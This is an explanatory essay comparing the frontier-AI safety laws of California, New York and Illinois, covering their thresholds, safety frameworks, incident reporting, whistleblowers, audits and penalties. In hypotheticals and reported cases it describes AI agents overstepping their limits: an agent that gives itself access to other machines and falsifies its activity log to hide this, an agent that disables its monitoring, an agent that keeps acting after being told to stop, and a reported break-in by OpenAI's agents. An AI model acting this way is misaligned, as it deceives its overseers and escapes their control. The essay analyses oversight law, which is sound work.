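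Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support open AI development, told Wiener that they shared the bill's goals but feared it would harm the open-source community. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener answered that the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and the limits on what a developer had to control already reflected that community's concerns. Those changes help people who build on an open model much more than they help a company deciding whether to publish one.

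Bengio was willing to accept fewer open releases. He pointed to an open-source model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, in violation of its terms of use, and noted that nobody could recall it. The two sides disagreed about whether a company should be free to publish a model that could help someone kill many people once its safeguards are removed, and no change to the shutdown clause could have settled that disagreement.

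### Liability for other people's misuse

Li also objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused a model, although no developer can predict every use. Representative Zoe Lofgren made a similar argument in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, and predicted that companies would stop releasing open models in response.

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model. A criminal group spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals, then uses its instructions to attack a power grid and does $600 million of damage. The group spent far less than $10 million, so it wouldn't be a developer under the bill, but the damage is large enough to be a critical harm. If ordinary websites gave the same instructions, the bill wouldn't count the harm against the company. If they didn't, a court would ask whether the company had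 taken reasonable care. The company would have a good defence if it had tested the model with its refusals removed and found that it gave attackers little help, but not if it had never considered the possibility.

So the bill didn't make developers automatically responsible for misuse, though some of the criticism implied it did. Wiener told Lawfare that people can already sue AI developers, and that it was inaccurate to claim the bill created a significant risk of liability where none existed.

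Still, the critics' concern about uncertainty was reasonable. Courts have little experience judging what counts as reasonable care in testing an AI model, and the bill required them to compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, which were new and changing quickly. The definitions also had a gap. Read literally, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a "derivative" of the old one. In the power-grid case, the state would have had to argue that the original model materially enabled the attack. The gap may have been a drafting mistake, but lawyers could have fought over it for years.

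### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate, Newsom (2024) argued that the state should evaluate "the system's actual risks" rather than regulate models by the cost and amount of computation behind them. He objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned that its focus on the biggest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

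The complaint about basic functions is only partly right. The bill covered models based on their size, but whether a developer could release one depended on the risk of critical harm. An airline that used a covered model to rebook flights would have had no duties under the bill. The developer would have had to write one protocol for the model, regardless of how many simple tasks customers used it for. But it would have had to pay for the protocol and the audits even if customers used the model only for simple tasks.

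Regulating AI by use would also miss much of what the bill was meant to prevent. A hospital can tell a regulator that it uses AI to make diagnoses, but someone planning a biological attack won't disclose their plans. Rules based on use are a sensible way to deal with bad diagnoses or unfair loan decisions, but a poor substitute for testing what a general-purpose model can do before the public has access to it.

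Newsom had a stronger argument about small models. The drug-design system that researchers turned to chemical weapons in 2022 was a specialised tool that surely cost far less than $100 million to train, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. The state agency could later have lowered the compute threshold, but the fixed dollar figure would still have excluded cheap models. This is a good reason to add a law on specialised models, but a weak reason to leave the largest ones unregulated. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor was saying the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

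Newsom also objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Wiener called any suggestion that it had no basis in evidence "patently absurd" and said that leading AI experts had helped write it. His office also cited a survey in which 73% of AI researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey showed that experts were worried, but it didn't measure what models could do or how fast they were improving, which is what Newsom had asked for. Newsom said that in the previous 30 days he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI.

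The best evidence of how much model size mattered to Newsom is that a year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and had no exemption for low-risk uses. As Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the new bill left out the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline and the penalties tied to compute cost. The expert report he commissioned after the veto may have changed his mind about thresholds. He may also have thought a crude measure of risk was acceptable for a law that mostly requires disclosure, but not for one that could block a release. Either way, he can't have had a fixed objection to the size threshold, and how much the bill required of developers probably mattered more to him.

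Politics must also have played some part. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials without the technical knowledge to judge the bill may have found a veto safer when so many companies were calling it dangerous. Wiener said that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature and he could still have changed it.

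Newsom has since moved closer to SB 1047's position on audits. In September 2026 he signed two laws, one setting criteria for independent AI verification organizations and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Those laws regulate auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to hire one.

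## What does SB 53 require?

SB 53 requires the companies that train the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they publish, and report the worst incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, it never bars a company from releasing a model. Much of it follows a report that Governor Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047.

### The working group's report

In September 2024 Newsom asked three academics to advise the state on frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had argued publicly against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who led the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group released a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and finished in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) does not support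 or oppose any particular bill.

The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that the state should draw on AI companies' expertise, because they know more about their models than any official does, but should also make sure that outsiders can check their claims. The group pointed to tobacco and oil companies, which had known more about the harm from their products than they told the public.

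They also thought a state could reasonably legislate before anyone got hurt. They argued that tests, simulations and historical comparisons also count as evidence, and that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage. Most of their own evidence on catastrophic risk was of this kind. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

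Senator Wiener announced a much expanded SB 53 on 9 July, three weeks after the final report, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The enacted bill took up some of the group's ideas more fully than others:

| Working group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices, security and testing before release | Adopted, for catastrophic risk only |
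| Disclose where training data comes from and how people use the models | Left out |
| Encourage independent evaluation and protect outside researchers legally | Companies must describe their use of outside evaluators, but need not hire any; no protection for researchers |
| Protect whistleblowers, and consider covering contractors | Protects certain employees, not contractors |
| Start with a narrow set of reportable incidents, and consider letting agencies widen it | Narrow set, which only the legislature can widen |
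| Match thresholds to a law's purpose and keep them adaptable | Computation and revenue, with yearly advice to the legislature on updating them |

The bill's thresholds fit the group's advice rather badly. Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying on training computation alone, and suggested using it as a cheap first filter. They were also wary of general measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build an influential and possibly risky model. SB 53 filters by computation and then by revenue, so its stricter duties would miss exactly that kind of company. (The group did accept that a revenue exemption makes sense if the aim is to shield start-ups.)

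Li, Chayes and Cuéllar nevertheless endorsed the law when Newsom signed it. They wrote in the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

### Who has which duties

SB 53 has the usual two tiers: frontier developers, which pass the threshold of 10^26 operations, and *large* frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably isn't covered, because the definition depends on the computation the developer itself used or plans to use.

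Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, disclose their risk assessments, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, according to the text in ETO AGORA. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that hid a critical safety incident would break the law but would face no civil penalty under the act.

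### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties refer to "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
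- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight excludes many cases. If a criminal gang used a model to write malware, approved each step of an attack on a power grid and caused $2 billion of damage, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because the gang supervised the model throughout. The definition would cover the attack if the gang had instead given an AI agent the target and left it to work alone. SB 1047 would have covered both attacks, provided that the model gave precise instructions in the first one.

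The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up over separate incidents. If a model stole $10 million from each of 200 companies in unrelated thefts, the total would also be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The act also excludes falls in a company's share price, harm from information that people could already get from other public sources, and lawful activity by the federal government.

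### The safety framework and the release report

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside evaluators, protection of model weights, incident response, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

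The company chooses what to promise on each topic. For example, its framework might commit it to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the model's refusals. If the company released such a model without the tests, it would violate SB 53. But if it deleted the commitment first, the release would comply with the new framework, which the company would have 30 days to publish with a justification for the change. The company might still violate the act if it left the old version online and misled people about what it was doing, because the act prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

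A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have to include little more than contact details, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model, can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

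### Internal use

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters, summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the agency.

The public never sees these summaries, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law. The word "any" leaves some doubt about how much a company must assess. The company's framework has to describe its approach to internal risks, but the act doesn't specify which tests the company should run or how often.

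### What a company must report as an incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The agency may let developers comply instead through any federal reporting scheme that is at least as strict.

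The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and most things that could go wrong with a model fit none of them.

**Stolen or altered weights.** Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights is reportable under this part only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If nobody was hurt, a company wouldn't have to report that foreign spies had copied its model, or that thieves had used a copy for $300 million of fraud. A company may be unable to tell what harm a stolen copy has caused, so it could miss an injury that makes the theft reportable.

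The definition includes **a catastrophe**, or "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". On the most natural reading, the harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and come about in one of the listed ways. This is the only part of the definition that property damage alone can satisfy. The state would presumably already know about harm on that scale.

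**Loss of control.** The event must be a "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The act doesn't define loss of control. If an agent kept opening valves in a chemical plant after the operators told it to stop, and burned a worker, the event would surely qualify. If it wiped a company's servers after being told to stop, the event would qualify only if the damage was large enough to count as a catastrophe.

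**Deception of the developer** is the only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage, so it is the state's main chance of an early warning. It counts only if the model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

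Suppose a developer's AI agent, while fixing ordinary software bugs, gives itself access to other machines and falsifies its activity log to hide this. That is deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exemption for evaluations would apply if engineers had set up the task to see whether the agent would falsify its log. It presumably wouldn't apply if they were only testing the agent's ability to fix bugs, because they hadn't designed the test to draw out deception. This provision might not cover an agent that broke through a restriction openly, and it wouldn't cover one that deceived only an outside company.

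Even the case of the agent with the falsified log requires a judgment about whether it demonstrates a materially greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The developer makes that judgment first and has an obvious interest in concluding that it doesn't.

A narrow definition of an incident fits the working group's advice. Bommasani and colleagues worried that broad criteria would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and wanted regular reviews to fix any gaps. SB 53 provides for such reviews only in part. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not on the definition of an incident. That omission soon mattered, because the state said that the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold, according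 to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

### Whistleblowers

A company may not punish a "covered employee", or use a contract to silence one, for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable superior about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also give monthly updates to people who complain anonymously and brief their officers and directors on complaints every quarter.

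These rules are more clearly linked to a specific event than the rest of the act is. Tran (2025) writes in *Governing Frontier AI* that OpenAI faced a backlash in May 2024 for pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that this built support for legal protection. The backlash was over the company's treatment of its staff, not an injury caused by an AI system.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. An engineer on a sales tool who saw an alarming test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.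 That law would help if the company was breaking its own framework, because SB 53 makes doing so illegal, but probably not if the company was doing something dangerous that its framework allowed.

(For this chapter the act uses a slightly wider definition of an incident, which includes theft of weights that leads only to property damage, and covers general-purpose models below the computation threshold. The wider version affects which employees have protection. It doesn't add to what companies must report.)

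### Penalties

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The amount depends on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The state doesn't have to show that the violation hurt anyone or posed an imminent threat, which SB 1047 would have required.

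For a company just over the revenue line, the maximum for one violation is

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of annual revenue

and for the biggest developers it is far less. SB 1047's limit for a first violation would have been about $14 million for a model that cost $139 million in computing. A fine under SB 53 is therefore unlikely to change a large company's mind about a valuable release. Bad publicity, or the prospect of using the violation as evidence in a lawsuit, might do more.

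### Is disclosure enough?

According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Critics think this is its central weakness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be badly inadequate as a federal law. A company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop any promise it came to regret. SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a serious catastrophic risk that it discovered in a model already on sale.

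These points describe the act correctly, but the last needs a qualification. SB 53 leaves other legal duties intact, so a company that knowingly left a dangerous model on the market could still face a negligence suit if someone was hurt. That risk gives the company a reason to act, but it doesn't let the state step in before the harm occurs.

ARI also objects that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises, so the Attorney General has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. The working group had written that transparency is often insufficient without verification, but SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* similarly describes the act as "disclosure of intentions". It rates the act against ten principles and finds that it aligns at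 most partially with each. Some of the low ratings concern things SB 53 never attempted, such as rules on the quality of training data, so they are weak evidence that the act fails at its own purpose. The rating for accountability, where the main gap is the lack of independent audits, is stronger evidence.

Defenders answer that a voluntary promise is worth more once a company can be sued for breaking it. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. Tran adds that the law requires disclosure from companies that had lagged behind, and mentions criticism of xAI for opaque safety testing. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047, including the investor Martin Casado and the former White House adviser Dean Ball, praised SB 53 as more balanced.

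The other argument for disclosure is that detailed safety rules would soon be out of date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma: if legislators don't know enough to write good rules, they can first require companies to produce the information. Singer and Cuéllar had also worked on the 2025 report, so they were partly assessing their own idea. *Trust but Verify* still calls for California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

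The speed at which AI changes is a persuasive reason not to specify tests in the law, since a list that legislators wrote in 2025 would look dated by now. It is a much less persuasive reason to leave out a basic duty, such as reducing a serious risk once the company has found it, because that duty doesn't depend on any particular technology.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. The Attorney General has many ways to show that a company broke a precise, ambitious framework but almost none to show that it broke a promise only to "consider appropriate safeguards", and companies' lawyers will presumably notice this. Public embarrassment over a vague framework pushes companies to be more specific, but it's hard to know how strongly, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard if that pressure turns out to be weak. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law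 Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakness of the final law to lobbying by the technology industry.

### Compliance since January 2026

Published frameworks are poor evidence that the law has worked, because the legislature noted in its findings that the major developers were already publishing them. CSIS also sees an emerging consensus around safety frameworks across several jurisdictions. A better test is whether companies now follow their frameworks more closely. Public disputes about whether companies follow their frameworks have mostly concerned OpenAI.

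The first allegation came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group made a second allegation in September. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control.

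Both complaints would have been much harder to make before 2026, when a broken safety promise was mainly an embarrassment. They are allegations from an outside group that has to rely on published documents. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is about how to interpret OpenAI's framework. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it required the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy. The complaint about missing assessments is easier for outsiders to check because they can see whether a document has been published. Neither complaint is known to have led to a penalty.

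The state has acted more visibly over the July break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). By then OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had asked California to extend the law to models still in training (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

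Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported confidentially. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year, starting on 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

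## What did New York and Illinois change?

New York's legislature passed a strict frontier-model law in June 2025 and replaced it nine months later with one very similar to California's SB 53. Illinois then copied much of the same text and added a requirement for an annual outside audit, which New York's legislators had cut from their own bill.

### The version New York passed in June 2025

The first version of the RAISE Act was more like SB 1047 than SB 53. It applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, whatever its revenue. Before deploying a frontier model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The act prohibited deployment if it would still create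 "an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage. It had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. As under SB 1047, the ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

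*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck's table for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists this prohibition under "strict liability". That label is misleading because strict liability makes a company responsible even if it took every reasonable precaution, whereas New York's prohibition applied only to unreasonable risks.

The bar would also have been hard to enforce against the developer of a model that helps criminals. If a person used the model to do the damage, the June text counted the harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and one user in 50 million tried it, the developer's lawyers would argue that an attack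 was a possible consequence of the release but hardly a probable one. The state would have had a much easier case against the developer of a model likely to do the damage by itself.

### When the audit duty disappeared

New York's RAISE Act has no counterpart to the audit required in Illinois, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in June 2025 that the act would require a qualified third party to review companies' safety plans, but it seems to have been describing an earlier draft.

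Legislators removed the audit requirement from the bill between 3 and 9 June, six months before it reached Governor Kathy Hochul. The New York State Senate's print of 3 June still required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, but the print of 9 June did not. According to PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, the Senate reprinted the bill with amendments on both dates, then passed it on 12 June by 58 votes to 1. Open States' page of the same title (2025) shows that the Assembly also reprinted its version on 9 June.

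| | 27 March 2025 | 3 June 2025 | 9 June 2025 (passed) | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 5% of compute cost | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
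| Maximum penalty, later violations | 15% of compute cost | $30 million | $30 million | $3 million |

On 9 June the legislators cut several other provisions, including a requirement that a newcomer write a safety protocol before training its first very expensive model, and a rule that counted harm by a human attacker if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely". Losing both the audit and the whistleblower protection was probably worse than losing either alone, because the attorney general would have had neither an auditor nor specially protected employees to tell her whether a developer was following its safety protocol. She could still have demanded the protocol itself, with almost nothing blacked out.

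### What the governor's rewrite changed

Governor Hochul signed the June text of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on a replacement, which they passed the following March. New York governors often negotiate changes this way, through what lawyers call a chapter amendment. The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one based on SB 53's definitions and duties.

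**The ban on releasing risky models** was removed, along with the duty to have appropriate safeguards. A large developer must now publish a framework and follow it. If the framework permits the release of a risky model, the act gives the state no way to object.

The amendments narrowed the act's **scope** in some ways and widened it in others. A start-up that has spent $200 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have had every duty in the act under the June text. Under the amended text, it has only the basic duties that SB 53 places on smaller frontier developers and, as in SB 53, faces no civil penalties for breaking them. The amended act also covers a model that reached 10^26 operations on cheap chips for $69 million. The June text would have covered that model only if it was made by distillation, because other models also needed a compute cost above $100 million.

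The definition of a catastrophe is now wider. It starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control, and omits the earlier "probable consequence" test, as Gluck notes in a second comparison. The wider definition would have mattered much more in the June version, where it determined whether a company could release a model.

**Incident reports** are still due within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows, but fewer events now count as incidents. The June text largely followed SB 1047's list, so a theft of model weights could count even if nobody was hurt. The amended act uses SB 53's list, in which such a theft counts only if someone dies or is injured. Bargaining in California had already narrowed that list. According to the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result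 in harm".

**Penalties** fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California had also cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million. The June text also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop a violation. Gluck still lists court orders among the amended act's remedies, but the act's section on violations mentions only monetary penalties. The attorney general may be able to get an order under another law, since the act leaves existing remedies in place.

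New York also gained a regulator with power to make rules, which California lacks. An office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. It can require further reporting or publication, including information about what happened after an incident. For example, if a developer reported, in the "short and plain statement" the act requires, that an agent had disabled its monitoring, the office could adopt a rule requiring developers to explain what caused such incidents and how they fixed the problem. California would need a new statute to do that. The office's power covers only information, so it probably couldn't be used to revive the audit requirement. The office also can't change the act's definition of an incident.

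Large developers will pay for the office. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, each must file a disclosure statement that names its owners, addresses and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The act gives the office no grounds to turn away a company whose model looks dangerous, so this is registration rather than licensing. A company that doesn't register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus its share of the office's costs.

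SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Gluck thinks the change of verb may have no practical effect. The words "in detail" seem more useful, because they give the attorney general an argument against a framework of vague promises.

The amendment moved the **start date** to 1 January 2027. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, but the June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law. New York's strict version was therefore technically in force for eight days, presumably without affecting anyone.

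### The audit that Illinois added

Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026, 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026) by the software vendor Airia. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. Illinois took its 72-hour deadline, penalties and disclosure statement from New York, though developers there must renew the statement every year. It took its whistleblower protections from California.

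Illinois's main addition is the audit, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Illinois legislators were already considering the idea in February 2025, when Representative Daniel Didech introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). That bill would have required a yearly audit and a public risk assessment every 90 days.

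#### What the auditor checks

Under the Illinois General Assembly's final text, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. That section contains the duties to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report with each new model, to send the state summaries of internal risk assessments, and not to mislead people about any of this. The auditor's report must include:

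- whether the developer has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, and how the auditor handled conflicts of interest
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed
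- the lead auditor's signature

If a company's framework promises that outside experts will try to break a model's safeguards before release, the auditor can ask for the experts' contract and test results, compare their dates with the release date, and report any release that came first. The auditor does not have to judge whether the experts tried hard enough or whether the model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework should pass easily.

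The audit also doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in Section 15. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor may look at those procedures, but doesn't have to find out whether the company reported a particular incident on time. New York's draft of 3 June 2025 put the audit and the reporting duty in the same section, so its audit covered reporting too.

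#### Who may do it

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which can't depend on the results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm that has worked with such experts could presumably qualify.

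Illinois doesn't license these auditors or make companies change them every few years. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, an old problem in financial auditing. The act also leaves "financial interest" undefined. The act surely rules out an audit firm that owns shares in the developer, but it's less clear whether it rules out one that earns large consulting fees from the developer.

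There may be few qualified auditors to choose from. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required audits, but only from 2030, which the California State Assembly said would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Illinois's start date is 2028, a year before California's new registry of AI auditors is due.

#### Who sees the results

Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company may bar them from taking notes or making copies and may require them to work on its premises. These restrictions are sensible for documents about cyberweapons or the protection of model weights, but they will slow a thorough auditor down.

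Illinois requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for access to the report may also get a version without trade secrets and security details. They will therefore have to trust the auditor more than New York officials would have under that state's 3 June draft, which would have let officials see everything except what federal law required the company to hide.

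#### The staged start

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that only some of its duties begin then:

- **From 1 January 2027:** the disclosure statement and the whistleblower protections. The text gives no later date for incident reports or for the reports that accompany new models, so these should start then too.
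- **From 1 January 2028:** the safety framework and the annual audit. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

The framework and audit duties start on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have almost no conduct under the framework duty to examine. The first audit covering a full year may not appear until 2029. The delay to the framework duty matters less because California already requires a framework from the same companies.

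Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine sees "substantially harmonized" legislation that amounts to a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine is more convincing on the frontier laws, because a company can write one framework for all three states, report incidents within 72 hours in each, and have the Illinois audit done once a year.

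### The same violations under five texts

To see how much these changes matter, suppose a large developer spends $500 million on computing to train its only frontier model. The developer promises outside testing before release in its framework, but releases the model without any. Some weeks later, one of its AI agents falsifies an activity log to hide that it has given itself access to other machines. Nobody is hurt, but the developer's engineers conclude that the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer reports the incident 20 days after discovering it.

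The first violation is the broken framework and the second is the late report. SB 1047's limits were 10% and then 30% of the training-compute cost, as the law firm Pillsbury summarized them:

first violation: 0.10 × $500 million = $50 million
second violation: 0.30 × $500 million = $150 million

The other four texts have fixed limits. For SB 53, Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, with no higher limit for repeat offenders.

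| Text | Deadline for the report | Maximum, first violation | Maximum, second violation | Would anyone outside have checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 72 hours | $50 million, but only with harm or an imminent threat | $150 million, on the same condition | Yes, an annual auditor |
| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | 72 hours | $10 million | $30 million | No |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | 15 days | $1 million | $1 million | No |
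| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | 72 hours | $1 million | $3 million | No |
| SB 315 (July 2026) | 72 hours | $1 million | $3 million | Yes for the framework, from 2028; not for the report |

These limits apply only if the late report counts as a "subsequent" violation, a word that neither New York nor Illinois defines. A company sued for both failures at once would argue that each was a first violation, which would reduce the total from $4 million to $2 million. The attorney general might argue that the company broke several promises and owes a penalty for each.

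New York's June 2025 text was the harshest of the five for a violation discovered before it does any damage. It allowed penalties of up to $40 million in this case, without proof of harm. SB 1047 has by far the largest figures in the table, but it might have produced no penalty here because nobody was hurt.

The maximum penalties are now much lower. If California, New York and Illinois all sued this company, together they could seek at most $3 million for the broken framework and $7 million for the late report. The $10 million total is 2% of what the company spent on computing for the model, and a quarter of what New York alone could have sought under its June text.

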